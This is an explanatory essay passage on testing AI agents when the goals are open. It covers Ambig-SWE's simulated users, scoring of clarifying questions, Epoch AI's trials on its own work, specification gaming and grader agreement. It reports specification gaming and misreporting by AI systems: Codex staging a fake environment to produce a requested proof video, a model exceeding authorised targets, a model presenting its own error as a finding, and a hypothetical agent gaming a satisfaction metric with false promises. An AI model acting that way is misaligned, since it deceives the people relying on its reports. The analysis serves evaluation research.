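*Ambig-SWE* withholds part of the goal from the agent and gives it to a simulated user, as *τ-bench* did with its simulated customers. A simulated user makes the test repeatable but also easier in some respects. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be more cooperative than a real one. It answers every question immediately, however many the agent asks. Deepseek-v2 tended to ask about details of the code that a real user often wouldn't know, which wasted turns.

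The summaries were also vaguer than most real requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with SWE-bench requests that reviewers had rejected as unclear, and found that the real requests contained more code, error messages, links and unfinished sentences. The team couldn't use those requests instead because nobody had complete versions to compare them with.

That difficulty applies to every test with a hidden goal. The simulated customer's wishes are fixed from the start, whereas a real customer may not know whether she wants a new kettle or only a lid until she hears that lids are available. If she decides during the conversation, the tester has no complete goal to hide.

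### Guessing and asking

Unclear tasks can reward luck. Suppose seven in ten customers with a damaged kettle want a new one. An agent that always sends a new kettle is right 70 per cent of the time, and one that always gives a refund is right at most 30 per cent, although neither has found out what anyone wants. Something similar may have happened in *Ambig-SWE*, where Qwen 3 Coder filled some of the gaps from its internal knowledge. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think its correct assumptions may have inflated its score in the hidden condition.

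A tester can use matched pairs to remove the advantage an agent gets from a fixed habit. Two customers send the same message about identical orders, but one wants a refund and the other wants a new kettle. An agent that always gives a refund, or always sends a new kettle, gets one of the two right and scores 50 per cent, while an agent that asks what the customer wants can get both right.

The tester can also score the questions themselves. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did this in two ways. They turned the model's knowledge before and after the conversation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measured the distance between them:

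$$d = 1 - \cos(E_{\text{before}}, E_{\text{after}}).$$

A distance of zero means that the answers added nothing. GPT-4o also rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how specific and new they were. By the distance measure, Claude Sonnet 4 gained almost as much information from the answers as Qwen 3 Coder (0.171 against 0.179), with about four questions per problem instead of six. Llama scored 0.101 and averaged fewer than three questions, which were often as general as "Are there any existing workarounds?"

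So researchers can score a question separately from the result, which largely answers the objection about luck. The measure is crude, though, because it gives all information equal weight. A customer's long account of how the parcel arrived could move the embedding further than the single word "refund". Asking good questions also doesn't guarantee that a model will solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 39.6 per cent of the problems and Haiku 26.8 per cent.

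*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different types of missing detail affect success on software tasks, and uses the results to train models to ask more productive questions. It covers only a single round of questions, so it doesn't address how an agent should follow up on an unhelpful answer.

Questions have a cost too, which a fair score should include. Let $g$ be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, $L$ the cost of a wrong guess and $c$ the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

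$$(1 - g)L > c.$$

If a wrong guess costs the shop 40 dollars and a question costs 2 dollars in delay and irritation, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5 per cent. If it is 70 per cent sure of its guess, the expected loss from not asking is 12 dollars. For a 1-dollar sticker, it should guess, because a mistake would cost less than a question. A tester who added up these costs over many cases would penalise both rash guesses and needless questions.

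### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on work with no hidden answer sheet. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a first attempt, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to get agents to carry out three tasks that people at Epoch had already done. He chose tasks that would be difficult for AI, and the agents failed all three.

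The group then assembled a larger set of regular tasks. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 of them, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a list of criteria that set the same standard as for human employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came top with an average of 65 per cent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

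A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so their benchmark scores did not predict this gap.

The models did best at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect from a contractor. The models were weaker at research. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

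Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be earning their points on the easier rubric items, so an average of 65 or 82 per cent doesn't mean that they could do that share of Epoch's work. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. Every piece of work in the October round would have needed revision or been sent back if a person had submitted it.

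The choice of tasks, by contrast, can make models look less capable than they are. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once a model can do it, the remaining set will always show models failing. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies only to the tasks that remain.

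### How many of the failures come from open goals

Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones, such as those requiring judgement or finding a pattern in examples. That fits the idea that open goals are the main difficulty, though looking at individual failures makes it less certain.

One failure clearly involved an open goal. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced one cluttered with information, while a human designer made a simple chart. Nobody can say in advance exactly how much information is too much, so the designer had to infer it from the examples. Picking the "most important" findings of a study is difficult for the same reason.

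Another failure had little to do with the goal being left open. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do, which no reasonable reading of the assignment would justify. GPT-6 Astra needed to check its own work, and a more detailed request would probably not have helped unless it mentioned that particular mistake. Relying on a first attempt also looks like a failure to check.

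Models can also fail when the goal is clear. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique that improved a model as much as one from a recent paper, which the agents' models had never seen. Success was measured by the gain in performance. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the paper's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results, based on a comparison with one technique.

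The conditions in *Ambig-SWE* suggest a way to separate these causes. The drop in score from the full to the hidden condition shows the effect of missing information, and the problems that a model fails even in the full condition show its other weaknesses. The published figures imply that Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed roughly half of the fully described problems, so other weaknesses lowered its score a great deal. Epoch could do something similar by giving each task twice, once with the grading rubric attached and once without. A sharp rise in scores with the rubric would mean that the models had mostly misjudged what Epoch wanted, while little change would mean that clearer instructions would not help much.

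### Specification gaming

Sometimes a system satisfies the goal as stated but not as intended, which researchers call specification gaming. Reward hacking is one form of it.

Suppose the shop judges its returns agent by how many customers don't write again within a week. The agent could score well by telling every customer that their refund will arrive in ten days. Customers would wait out the week, so the score would rise even if the agent issued no refunds. The shop had specified only one sign of customer satisfaction, though it thought the goal was closed because a program can count the messages.

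Specification gaming is therefore a problem of open goals, even though the goal looks precise. An instruction such as "sort this out for the customer" is clearly incomplete, so the agent has a reason to ask for details. The gap is harder to see in a numerical target, and an agent that treats the number as the whole goal has no reason to ask. The better that agent is at finding ways to reach the target, the more likely it is to find one that its developers would have ruled out.

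*Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, a programmer's essay, describes a 2025 case in which the programmer asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug and then prove its answer with a video. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but when the programmer repeated the steps by hand, the bug did not appear as shown. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that staged the failure. This met the request for a video but did not provide the evidence the programmer wanted.

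A single story can't show how often this happens, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces the model of that name, gives a rate for a related behaviour. On difficult or impossible tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the authorised target 48 per cent of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra never did. Impossible tasks are a good way to look for this behaviour because an agent that reports success on one must have done something other than what the tester meant.

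Going outside an authorised target breaks a limit that someone has set, so it is not a pure case of specification gaming, which exploits something the instructions left out. But both can happen because finishing the task counts for more than the conditions attached to it. The fall from 48 per cent to zero suggests that developers can reduce the problem a lot once they know which boundary to test, though gaps that nobody has thought of are harder to address.

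### Who decides whether the work succeeded

When a test doesn't fully define success in advance, someone has to judge afterwards whether the agent succeeded. For the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, a panel of 40 people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the work (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, according to Import AI (2026).

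Asking judges whether a reasonable client would accept the work lets them reject it for a fault that nobody listed beforehand. But it also leaves them room to be impressed by the wrong things. HRD America's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that polished visual work can sway human judgement.

Written criteria reduce that risk by giving graders particular things to look for, but the tester must still decide how to combine them into a score. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks built from long office projects with thousands of scattered messages and files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3 per cent of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The two figures can easily be far apart because a model that misses few criteria overall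 can still miss at least one on most tasks, just as a small error rate at each step spoils many long runs. A client who would reject a report for one wrong number needs the stricter figure, but the average is enough for a client who expects to edit a draft.

Hand grading is slow, so testers often use a language model as the judge. This worked poorly for ranking questions in *Ambig-SWE*, where GPT-4o gave all the capable models about 4 out of 5 while the embedding measure showed differences between them. Model judges can also be biased. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious problem if the same model does the work and grades it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares an automated reviewer of research papers with other forms of review and concludes that the automated one "cannot be trusted in isolation".

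People disagree as well. In MYCIN's evaluation, eight specialists split evenly over whether penicillin alone was acceptable treatment. Simple agreement rates can make such disagreement look smaller than it is. Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 pieces of work, and they agree on 72 of the 100. If each had handed out passes at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

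$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.13,$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These two graders are hardly applying the same standard at all.

Even a single grader's standard may shift over a day. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one evening. A script that checked the scores showed that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. Graders can limit this drift by marking work in random order and returning to a few early pieces at the end.

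More careful grading won't remove every disagreement. Suppose two managers at the kettle shop grade the same run, in which the agent sent a new kettle to replace a cracked lid. One passes it because the customer was delighted. The other fails it because a lid would have cost a tenth as much. Both have read the record correctly, but the shop has never decided how much a delighted customer is worth. Until it does, neither the agent nor another manager can find the right answer by studying the case more closely.
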